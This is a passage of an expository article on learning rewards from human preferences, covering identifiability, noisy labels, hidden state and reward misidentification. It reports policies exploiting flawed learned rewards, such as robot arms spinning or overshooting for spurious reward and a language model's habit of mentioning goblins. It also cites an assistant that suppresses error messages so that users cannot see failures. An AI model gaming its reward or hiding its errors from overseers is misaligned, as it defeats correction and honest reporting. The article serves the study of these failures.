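# Reward misidentification from noisy preference labels and hidden state

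## What does it mean to recover a reward, and when has the learner got it wrong?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a numerical score for behaviour, called the reward, from what people choose or do. A second algorithm trains an agent to collect as much of that reward as possible. The approach suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as scrambling an egg or answering a question tactfully. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips from simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward network to these choices and trained an agent on the fitted reward. Developers of language models later adopted the same method,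 using pairs of written responses instead of clips.

An inferred reward can predict people's judgements well and still produce an agent that behaves badly. Wrong labels contribute to this failure, as do facts unavailable to the people or the algorithm. Identifying the failure takes care because a learned reward can also differ harmlessly from the true one.

### The setting

A robot arm feeds a person who cannot hold a spoon, and an evaluator compares two recordings of it. The evaluator prefers the recording in which the food goes into the patient's mouth to the one in which the arm jerks and most of the food lands on the floor. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated version of this task in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their evaluator was a program that compared recordings by a known formula, so they could later check the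 learned reward against the true one.

At each moment the robot is in a state $s$ (where the spoon is, how the joints are bent, where the food has gone) and takes an action $a$ (how hard to drive each joint). A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete sequence of states and actions. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

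$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. In the simulated feeding task, the true reward penalizes large movements and distance between the spoon and the mouth. It also includes a term for where the food ends up and terms for the patient's comfort, such as how hard the robot presses.

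A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose actions. Its quality is the average return of the trajectories it produces, so the best policy has the highest average return. The reward model $\hat r$ is a function, usually a neural network, that the learner fits to the evaluator's labels. For language models, it commonly assigns one number to a whole response. Training then optimizes the policy for a high return under $\hat r$, in the hope that its return under $r$ will also be high.

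### How a choice carries information about reward

To work back from choices to rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ depend only on the gap between their returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

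Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win.

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the evaluator picks the trajectory with the higher return. Suppose the neat delivery has a return 2 points above the spill. At $\beta = 1$ the evaluator prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 88%. At $\beta = 0.5$ that falls to 73%, and at $\beta = 3$ it passes 99%. At $\beta = 0$ every label is random. When two trajectories have equal returns, the odds are even whatever $\beta$ is, so the model concentrates mistakes on close calls. It gives almost no probability to an evaluator seeing an enormous difference and pressing the wrong button. A flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the intended one, describes such errors.

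Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification for the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If a person's choices are, on average, within a certain margin of the best option, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible, they follow exactly this exponential form. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

Given a set of labelled pairs, the learner adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model to maximise the likelihood of the labels,

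$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \prod_{(A,B)} \sigma\big(\hat G_\theta(A) - \hat G_\theta(B)\big),$$

where $A$ is the preferred trajectory in each pair and $\hat G_\theta$ is the return under the reward model. In practice the learner minimises the negative logarithm of this product. A label that agrees with an 88% prediction then costs 0.13, and a label that contradicts it costs 2.13, so a confident prediction pays heavily for each label that goes the other way. The parameter $\beta$ has dropped out because halving it and doubling every reward would leave all the probabilities as they were. The labels alone cannot fix the scale of the reward, and the best policy does not depend on it.

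Comparisons are not the only source of evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning a person demonstrates the task, and the learner asks which reward would make that demonstration a sensible thing to do. Jeon and colleagues put both under one formula. A comparison is a choice between the two trajectories on the screen; a demonstration is a choice from every trajectory the person could have produced:

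$$P(\tau_{\text{demo}}) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau_{\text{demo}})}}{\sum_{\tau} e^{\beta G(\tau)}}.$$

They illustrate the difference with a small grid world, where a robot has to reach a goal and may cross a rug on the way. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it gives information only about the rug, since both paths end at the goal. A demonstrated path around the rug also gives information about the goal, because the person could have walked somewhere else. But nobody shows the learner the full set of options, and if it assumes the wrong set, it may infer the wrong reward. Comparisons are also useful when a machine's body is nothing like a human's, because a person can recognise good movement in it but may be unable to demonstrate it.

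### What unlimited data can recover

Take the most favourable case. The evaluator sees everything that bears on the reward and chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with a known $\beta$. The learner has unlimited labels for every pair of possible trajectories, so it knows each choice probability $p$ exactly. Since $\sigma$ never gives the same output for two different inputs, the learner can run it backwards:

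$$G(A) - G(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, a preference rate of 88% means that the preferred trajectory's return is 2 points higher. The choice probabilities give the gap between every trajectory's return and that of one reference trajectory, so they determine the return function up to an additive constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the underlying theorem, and Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate it in this form. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's average return by the same amount.

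Comparisons of whole sessions don't determine the reward of each individual state. Suppose every feeding session begins and ends with an empty spoon, and there is no discounting. If we change the reward so that the robot earns an extra point whenever the spoon fills and loses a point whenever it empties, the additions cancel within each session and every return stays the same. Comparing whole sessions therefore can't reveal the change, and the change doesn't affect the choice of policy. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories fail to detect exactly two kinds of change: shaping of this kind, with $\Phi$ equal at all starting states, and arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions the agent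 can never reach.

"Recovering the reward" therefore means something looser than getting every number right. For training a policy, a reward is identifiable when unlimited data determine it up to changes that don't change the best policy. The reward is identifiable in this sense in the favourable case.

That result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who never errs reveals only the order of the returns, because they give the same label whether the gap is narrow or wide. When outcomes involve chance, the order may not be enough to identify the better policy. Suppose a steady delivery always has a return of 1, while a quick swing of the arm has a return of either 0 or some high value, with equal probability. If the high value is 3, the swing averages 1.5 and is the better policy, but if the high value is 1.5, the swing averages 0.75 and is the worse one. The order of the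 three outcomes is the same in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of mistakes shows how wide each gap is, but Skalse and colleagues caution that their result depends heavily on the noise having precisely that form and on infinite data.

Real choices need not have that form. Return gaps must add up, so if $A$'s return is 2 points higher than $B$'s and $B$'s is 1 point higher than $C$'s, then $A$'s must be 3 points higher than $C$'s, which at $\beta = 1$ means $A$ is chosen over $C$ 95% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the general condition that the log-odds of the choices, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. When they do not, no reward function reproduces the choices exactly, but the fitting procedure still returns one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee,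 Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that with unlimited data the learner ends up with the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the choices do fit the model, the learner recovers their probabilities, but this guarantee covers only pairs that appear in the data.

### When the learner has got it wrong

The reward with the extra point for filling the spoon assigns the wrong values to individual states but would still train a good robot, so a useful test of failure has to measure behaviour. Tien and colleagues use "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons but the policy trained on it does badly under the true reward. In their feeding task, the reward model predicted nearly 98% of held-out labels, but the policy trained on it fed the patient far less reliably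 than one trained on the true reward.

A policy can behave badly because the learned reward is wrong or because policy training failed. To tell which, they use the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward scores higher despite behaving badly, the fault lies in the reward rather than in policy training.

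They also draw a causal diagram of how this can happen. Causal features, $x$, influence the true reward. In the feeding task, these include the offset between spoon and mouth and the amount of food on the floor. Nuisance features, $z$, such as the angles of the robot's joints, don't influence the true reward but are still part of the reward model's input. They may still vary with the causal features, because the two share a cause or because of how the recordings were collected. Unobserved features, $u$, influence the true reward but are missing from the input. Label noise, $\eta$, represents the evaluator's errors and biases and affects the label directly.

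The learner receives only the inputs and the labels, and the diagram shows two ways it can predict those labels well without finding the right reward. It can rely on a nuisance feature that happens to correlate with a causal one, or it can misuse a causal feature by learning a relationship that holds in the recordings but not elsewhere. Held-out comparisons usually come from the same set of recordings, so testing on them reveals neither error. Tien and colleagues present the diagram as a typical case, not a complete account, because a feature may matter in one context and be irrelevant in another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies the same term to agents that fail once a distracting feature disappears or changes.

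Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the training reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward only for collecting a coin but learns to head for the end of the level.

### Three kinds of hidden state

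In the favourable case, the evaluator and the learner both had every relevant fact. A hidden state is a fact that one of them lacks and that bears on the reward or the judgement. It matters a good deal who lacks the fact and what it is about.

The environment may hide something from the evaluator. A camera behind the patient's shoulder would not show food dropping into the patient's lap. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant that runs installation commands and can suppress error messages, so a user who sees none cannot tell whether anything went wrong. In their model, the user has a belief, which is a probability distribution over what might have happened given what was visible, and compares average returns under that belief. Even a perfectly consistent evaluator then judges behavior by how it looks, and in some settings no amount of this feedback can remove all the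 ambiguity about the reward.

Alternatively, the evaluator sees the fact but the learner's input omits it, which makes it the unobserved feature $u$ in the causal diagram. For example, the evaluator watches food fall off the spoon and marks the recording down, but the reward model receives only the position of the spoon and the posture of the arm. The label is correct, but the learner has to fit it using only the features it receives.

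The remaining kind concerns the evaluator's own unrecorded circumstances. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The term also covers missing facts about the environment, but most of the paper's examples concern the annotators, such as who they are or whether they were told to prefer helpful answers or harmless ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) adds states that change during a single interaction, such as a reader's growing frustration or their confidence that a text will turn out to be coherent.

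Such circumstances can affect both which answers people compare and how they judge them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) considers a chatbot whose users write the prompts and also judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like such answers. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of jargon on the judgements from the effect of the user's expertise. The paper shows that differences in reward are identifiable if each label reflects the person's actual preference for that pair, if no unrecorded factor influences both the pairs and the judgements, and if every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. The medical example violates the second condition because the user's expertise is unrecorded.

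Attention is harder to classify. Xing points out that votes may split evenly because the options are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. This would matter little if evaluators gave every comparison the same attention, because attention would then act like $\beta$ and only rescale the reward. But uneven attention can produce a misleading ranking. For example, a subtle factual error in a fluent answer might barely affect the votes, even though it is visible to the evaluator.

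## How can a reward model predict preferences well and still train a bad policy?

Reward misidentification can occur even when every label is correct and nothing relevant is hidden. Tien and colleagues showed this in 2022 with three simulated robot tasks. Misidentification got worse when they added label noise and removed inputs.

In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. Feeding is the spoon task from the previous section, and in Itch Scratching a robot must scratch a particular spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories of varying quality. Pairing them all made $324 \times 323 / 2 = 52{,}326$ comparisons, and a program labelled each pair by its true returns. A small neural network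 learned a reward from these labels. The researchers then trained a policy on that reward for one million steps of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that lead to more reward.

The policy results below are averages over three random seeds. Test accuracy comes from 1,770 comparisons among 60 new trajectories. Figures in brackets are for a policy trained for just as long on the true reward.

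| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 (0.827) | 45.0 (3.4) | −42.7 (−5.6) |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 (0.990) | 277.2 (124.0) | −27.4 (128.9) |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 (0.970) | 16.6 (10.3) | −47.2 (248.4) |

In all three tasks, the bad policy gets a higher return under the learned reward than the well-behaved policy does. (The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so these returns are meaningful only relative to each other.) Failed policy training therefore does not explain the bad policy, since it should have led to a low return under the learned reward. Even perfect training on this reward would not select the well-behaved policy, because the bad one scores higher.

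The same test can also show that the learned reward is not the main problem. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a reward learned from 780 comparisons gave the bad policy a return of 1,608 and the good one 1,101, so the learner had misidentified the reward. With 7,140 comparisons the two policies scored about the same, and with 52,326 the good policy scored 816 and the bad one 191. The policy trained on that last reward still ran badly, but this time mostly because of problems in policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the better result to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs.

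### From a correlation to a bad policy

In Feeding, the true reward penalises distance between spoon and mouth in any direction. Most of the recordings show the spoon coming towards the mouth from the front. Simplify to one dimension and let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The correct penalty is $-|d|$. But

$$-|d| = -d \quad \text{whenever } d \ge 0,$$

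so as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, a reward of $-d$ fits the labels just as well. Twenty centimetres behind the mouth, the correct term is −20 and the other is +20. The network learned something close to $-d$. A policy trained on it brings the spoon to the face and then keeps going, past the mouth and behind the head, and its learned reward rises all the way. Few if any recordings show a spoon back there, so there was next to nothing in the labels to contradict the error.

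The spinning Reacher arm exploits joint speed, a feature that should not affect the reward. The true reward in that task depends only on the distance to the target and the effort at the joints. In the recordings, however, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network learned a small positive weight on speed. Suppose the weight is 0.05. A speed of 2 then adds 0.1 to the reward, too little to change the ranking of most recorded pairs, while a speed of 100 adds 5. The trained policy folds the arm and spins it very fast. The reward model correctly ranks recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. It ranks the folded arm higher only when the arm spins at speeds absent from the recordings.

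The reward learned for Itch Scratching had both errors. It used signed distance and put too much weight on the movements of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

What these cases share is distribution shift. Test accuracy is an average over the kind of behaviour that the evaluator labelled, and the policy goes on to produce behaviour of another kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that good prediction on the first distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the second. Policy training also looks for trouble, in a sense. Once the learned and true returns are on the same scale, the average learned return of a policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

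$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat G] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat G - G].$$

Training raises the left-hand side, which it can do by improving the true return or by steering the policy towards trajectories whose return the reward model overestimates, and the procedure does not distinguish between the two.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for reaching states and actions unlike the recorded ones. They trained a second network to tell recorded states and actions from the policy's own, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. They concluded that the policy had exploited errors in the penalty as well as in the reward, though they still expect that some other form of penalty could work.

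A later experiment isolated the role of the correlation by changing only colour. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a simulated robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in every training comparison the larger cube is red. A standard reward model correctly predicted 98.0% of held-out labels. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The accuracy of a version that used camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. The size of the drop varied greatly between tasks. When the task was to push the larger cube, which was blue in training, the model without images lost only about one percentage point.

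### Changing the inputs and the network

If irrelevant inputs cause the problem, removing them may help. Eight of Reacher's thirteen inputs are distractors: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues found that removing all eight drastically improved the policy, and that performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors generally helped in Itch Scratching too, but the robot still didn't learn to scratch.

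It did not help on Feeding, where the misused input is the offset between spoon and mouth. The true reward depends on that offset, so it has to remain an input. The network learned the wrong function of it.

Deleting or penalising one distractor can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a small Llama model trained on a learned reward minus a penalty for length, a common correction because reward models tend to favour long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers' explanation is that features like length and confidence correlate with each other as well as with quality,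 and a policy that can no longer gain reward from one will gain it from another.

Larger reward networks did not solve the problem in the robot tasks. Results improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with all 52,326 comparisons. On Reacher, they improved at first and then fell below the result for the smallest network, and extra capacity tended to hurt on the small datasets. Larger networks matched the true reward more closely on the recorded states but less closely on the states that policies later visited.

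Itch Scratching was the hardest task to fix. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, far enough from the previous contact point and with a force below a set limit. The reward model's input included everything needed to work this out, such as the previous position and force. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks and fewer distractors, all with perfect labels, but the robot still did not learn to scratch. Performance rose sharply when they added one input, "scratched", which records whether a valid scratch has just happened. They suspect that the learner settles on simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory and so misses a rule in which several inputs matter only in combination. If they are right, the relevant information must be in a form the learner will pick up, not just present somewhere in the input.

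### When average accuracy hides the error

The policies described so far failed in situations the labels did not cover. A reward model can also misjudge behaviour that is already common and still predict preferences well on average, if its other judgements are good enough. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before any training on the reward, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%.

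A random success got a higher score than a random failure 85.0% of the time, which looks respectable. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 53.9%. These failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$0.850 \approx 0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.91.$$

The 0.91 is for the remaining failures, which are easy to score low because the robot mostly made little progress. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. The pattern also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, but only to 10.0% after training on the true signal.

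Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores above the outcomes it competes with. Opening any drawer scores well above fumbling, so a wrong outcome can become more frequent even if the reward model never ranks it above success. They used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of a block-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

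Reward models for language show similar blind spots. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an irrelevant feature can gain weight either by predicting the winner directly or by varying together with a feature that matters. Length does at least the first, since the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, according to figures cited by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, on one such dataset and tested it on pairs with a known better answer. Averaged over five training runs, it chose correctly in 87.6% of pairs when the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but in 42.4%, below chance, when style favoured the worse answer. If a test set had few pairs of the second kind, the problem would barely affect the model's overall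 accuracy.

That experiment examined only the reward model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested how the error affects the policy. It compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was nearly identical, at 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark and 87.9% and 88.5% on another. Each then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model under the same settings. The reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

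The reward models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Lai and colleagues give the example of a reward model that correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to an upset user, but does so because the reply has bullet points. On the first benchmark, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 59.0% for RRM-32B. Across all the reward models they used for training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The exact correlations are not very reliable because there were only a handful of such models. The mismatch rates depend on another language model, which both prepared the reference explanations and judged the matches. The divergence between the two policies does not depend on the correlations or on that model's judgments.

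*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one of those benchmarks, found that accuracy could roughly identify the weakest reward models. Above that level, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. But when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy, as one would expect if the score is a poor measure of accuracy on unfamiliar outputs.

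Spurious features in rewards have also affected a deployed product. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the personality, but they contained two thirds of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality, even though the reward applied only when it was on.

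## What do wrong labels do to the learned reward?

The robot policies in the last section failed even though every label was correct. Labels from people are less reliable, and asking the same person the same question twice is one way to measure how much less.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. ChatGPT users compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, one written with stored facts about the user and one without. Three days later, ten of the users judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

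A rough calculation turns this into a flip rate. Suppose each person has a settled preference, and each recorded label reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Two labels for the same pair then agree if both are right or both are reversed:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 0.68,$$

which gives $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Under these assumptions, a reward model that knew every preference exactly would match only 80% of the recorded labels. The real rate could well be lower. Ten people is a small sample, some of them may have changed their minds in three days, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the first.

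Agreement between people varies widely from one dataset to another. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. A weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of language-model answers, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where three to five did. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, reports more than 0.8 for every category of task. These figures may differ partly because they cover different sets of annotations. Zhang and colleagues used all the annotations in HelpSteer2, whereas its original release leaves out examples with high disagreement.

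### Mistakes and real disagreement

Agreement can be low without anyone having made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues looked at the pairs where annotators preferred opposite answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. That left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why the annotators had disagreed.

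Length was the most common reason for disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Factual errors and other defects in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively. Overall, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters like style or an unclear request. Classifying the causes also took some judgement, and the researchers' agreement on them was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

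A learner that pools everyone's labels may be unable to distinguish differences in preference from labeling errors. If 10% of evaluators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else, the pooled labels have the same frequencies as labels from a like-minded group with a flip rate of 10%. Correcting the labels makes sense for the like-minded group, but it would erase the minority's preferences in the divided one.

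Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100. In 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, the researchers judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. Only four looked like careless errors. In one of these, the same person scored a response that just repeated the prompt 47 one time and 1 another.

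The Bradley-Terry model can accommodate some of this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who would choose $A$ over $B$ in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for $A$, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. The greetings don't fit this description, and neither do ratings that depend on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0.

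The errors may also be biased in one direction, in which case they would not average out as random flips might. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The limits of the scale could explain some of this, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. The bias might also affect comparisons less than ratings, because a lenient person is lenient towards both options.

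### Simulated evaluators

Experiments on label noise mostly use simulated evaluators, because nobody can observe a person's true reward to check their labels against it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defined a set of simulated evaluators that later researchers have reused. Each differs in one way from an oracle, which always prefers the clip with the higher return.

| Evaluator | What it does | Setting in B-Pref |
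|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model | $\beta = 1$ |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both clips have low returns | a minimum return |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close | a minimum gap |
| Mistaken | Reverses the oracle's label at random | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |

The myopic evaluator multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$, so earlier rewards count for less, the reverse of ordinary discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value.

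The stochastic and mistaken evaluators both produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. At $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 10 points, the stochastic evaluator would choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. The mistaken evaluator gets one label in ten wrong however large the gap is. The stochastic evaluator's error rate at $\beta = 1$ depends on how much returns typically differ. It is nearly perfect if they differ by hundreds of points and close to guessing if they differ by fractions of a point.

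Lee and colleagues tried these evaluators on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, collecting new labels as the policy improved. The two learning algorithms they tested did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken evaluators. On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, ties and skipped comparisons sometimes led to better policies than the oracle's labels did. The oracle has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and a tie may be more informative in those cases.

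### When mistakes carry information

As the first section explained, when an evaluator's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, their frequency indicates the size of the reward gap between two options, which error-free choices cannot do. At $\beta = 1$, the evaluator chooses the worse option in about 269 of 1,000 comparisons when the gap is 1 point, 119 when it is 2 points, and 18 when it is 4 points.

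In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved a similar result for people who demonstrate a task. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two actions, and a learner has a long list of candidate rewards, all of which make the first action better. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so the learner cannot tell which candidate is right. A person who makes logistic errors sometimes takes the second action, and how often depends on the gap in reward between the two. If each candidate implies a different gap, the frequency identifies the reward exactly.

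Other kinds of irrationality can also help. In small, randomly generated decision problems, Chan and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic or prone to overestimate their control over events, among other biases. With enough data, the learner could learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour, provided the bias had the right strength and the learner knew about it. This was true of every bias they tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

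In a simulated driving task, the learner had to work out which of four rewards a driver had. The rewards differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so watching them provided almost no information (0.004, on a scale where 1.39 would identify the reward completely). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if their reward valued speed enough, so watching them provided more information (0.70).

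All of this requires a good model of the errors. When the learner treated people with systematic biases as if they made only logistic errors, it sometimes ended up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The learner assumes logistic errors and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. But an approximate model was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias usually helped even if the learner was wrong about its strength.

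### How random flips distort the gaps

Unlike a systematic bias, random flips favour neither option, and they leave the better option ahead as long as the flip rate is below 50%. But they damage the information about how much better that option is.

Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator intends to choose $A$. The record shows $A$ as the winner if the evaluator intended $A$ and no flip occurred, or if they intended $B$ and a flip did occur:

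$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

A learner that doesn't allow for flips treats $q$ as if it were $p$. At $\beta = 1$ it therefore estimates the gap as $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. With a flip rate of 10% and unlimited labels, this gives:

| True gap | Intended choices for $A$ ($p$) | Recorded choices for $A$ ($q$) | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
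| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

Because $q$ cannot exceed $1-\varepsilon$, no estimated gap can exceed $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. That limit is 2.20 here. It would be 1.39 at the 20% flip rate estimated from the repeated ChatGPT comparisons and 4.60 at a 1% flip rate.

The training loss explains the shrinkage. Suppose the true gap is 10 and the reward model predicts it correctly. Its loss is almost zero on a label that agrees with the prediction and about 10 on a label that disagrees, so with one reversed label in ten its average loss is about 1.0. Predicting a gap of 2.20 would be wrong, but it would fit the labels better, with an average loss of 0.33.

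Wrong labels shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. A gap of 1 shrinks by 22% and a gap of 4 by nearly half. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the effect would be the same as lowering $\beta$ and would do no harm. Because the shrinkage is uneven, the estimated gaps no longer add up. If $A$ is 2 points better than $B$, and $B$ is 2 points better than $C$, the estimates for the two steps add up to 2.83, while a direct comparison of $A$ with $C$ gives 2.05. No set of returns matches all three estimates, so the learner can only fit them approximately.

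This can reverse a decision. As an illustration, take a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The gamble is truly worth

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1,$$

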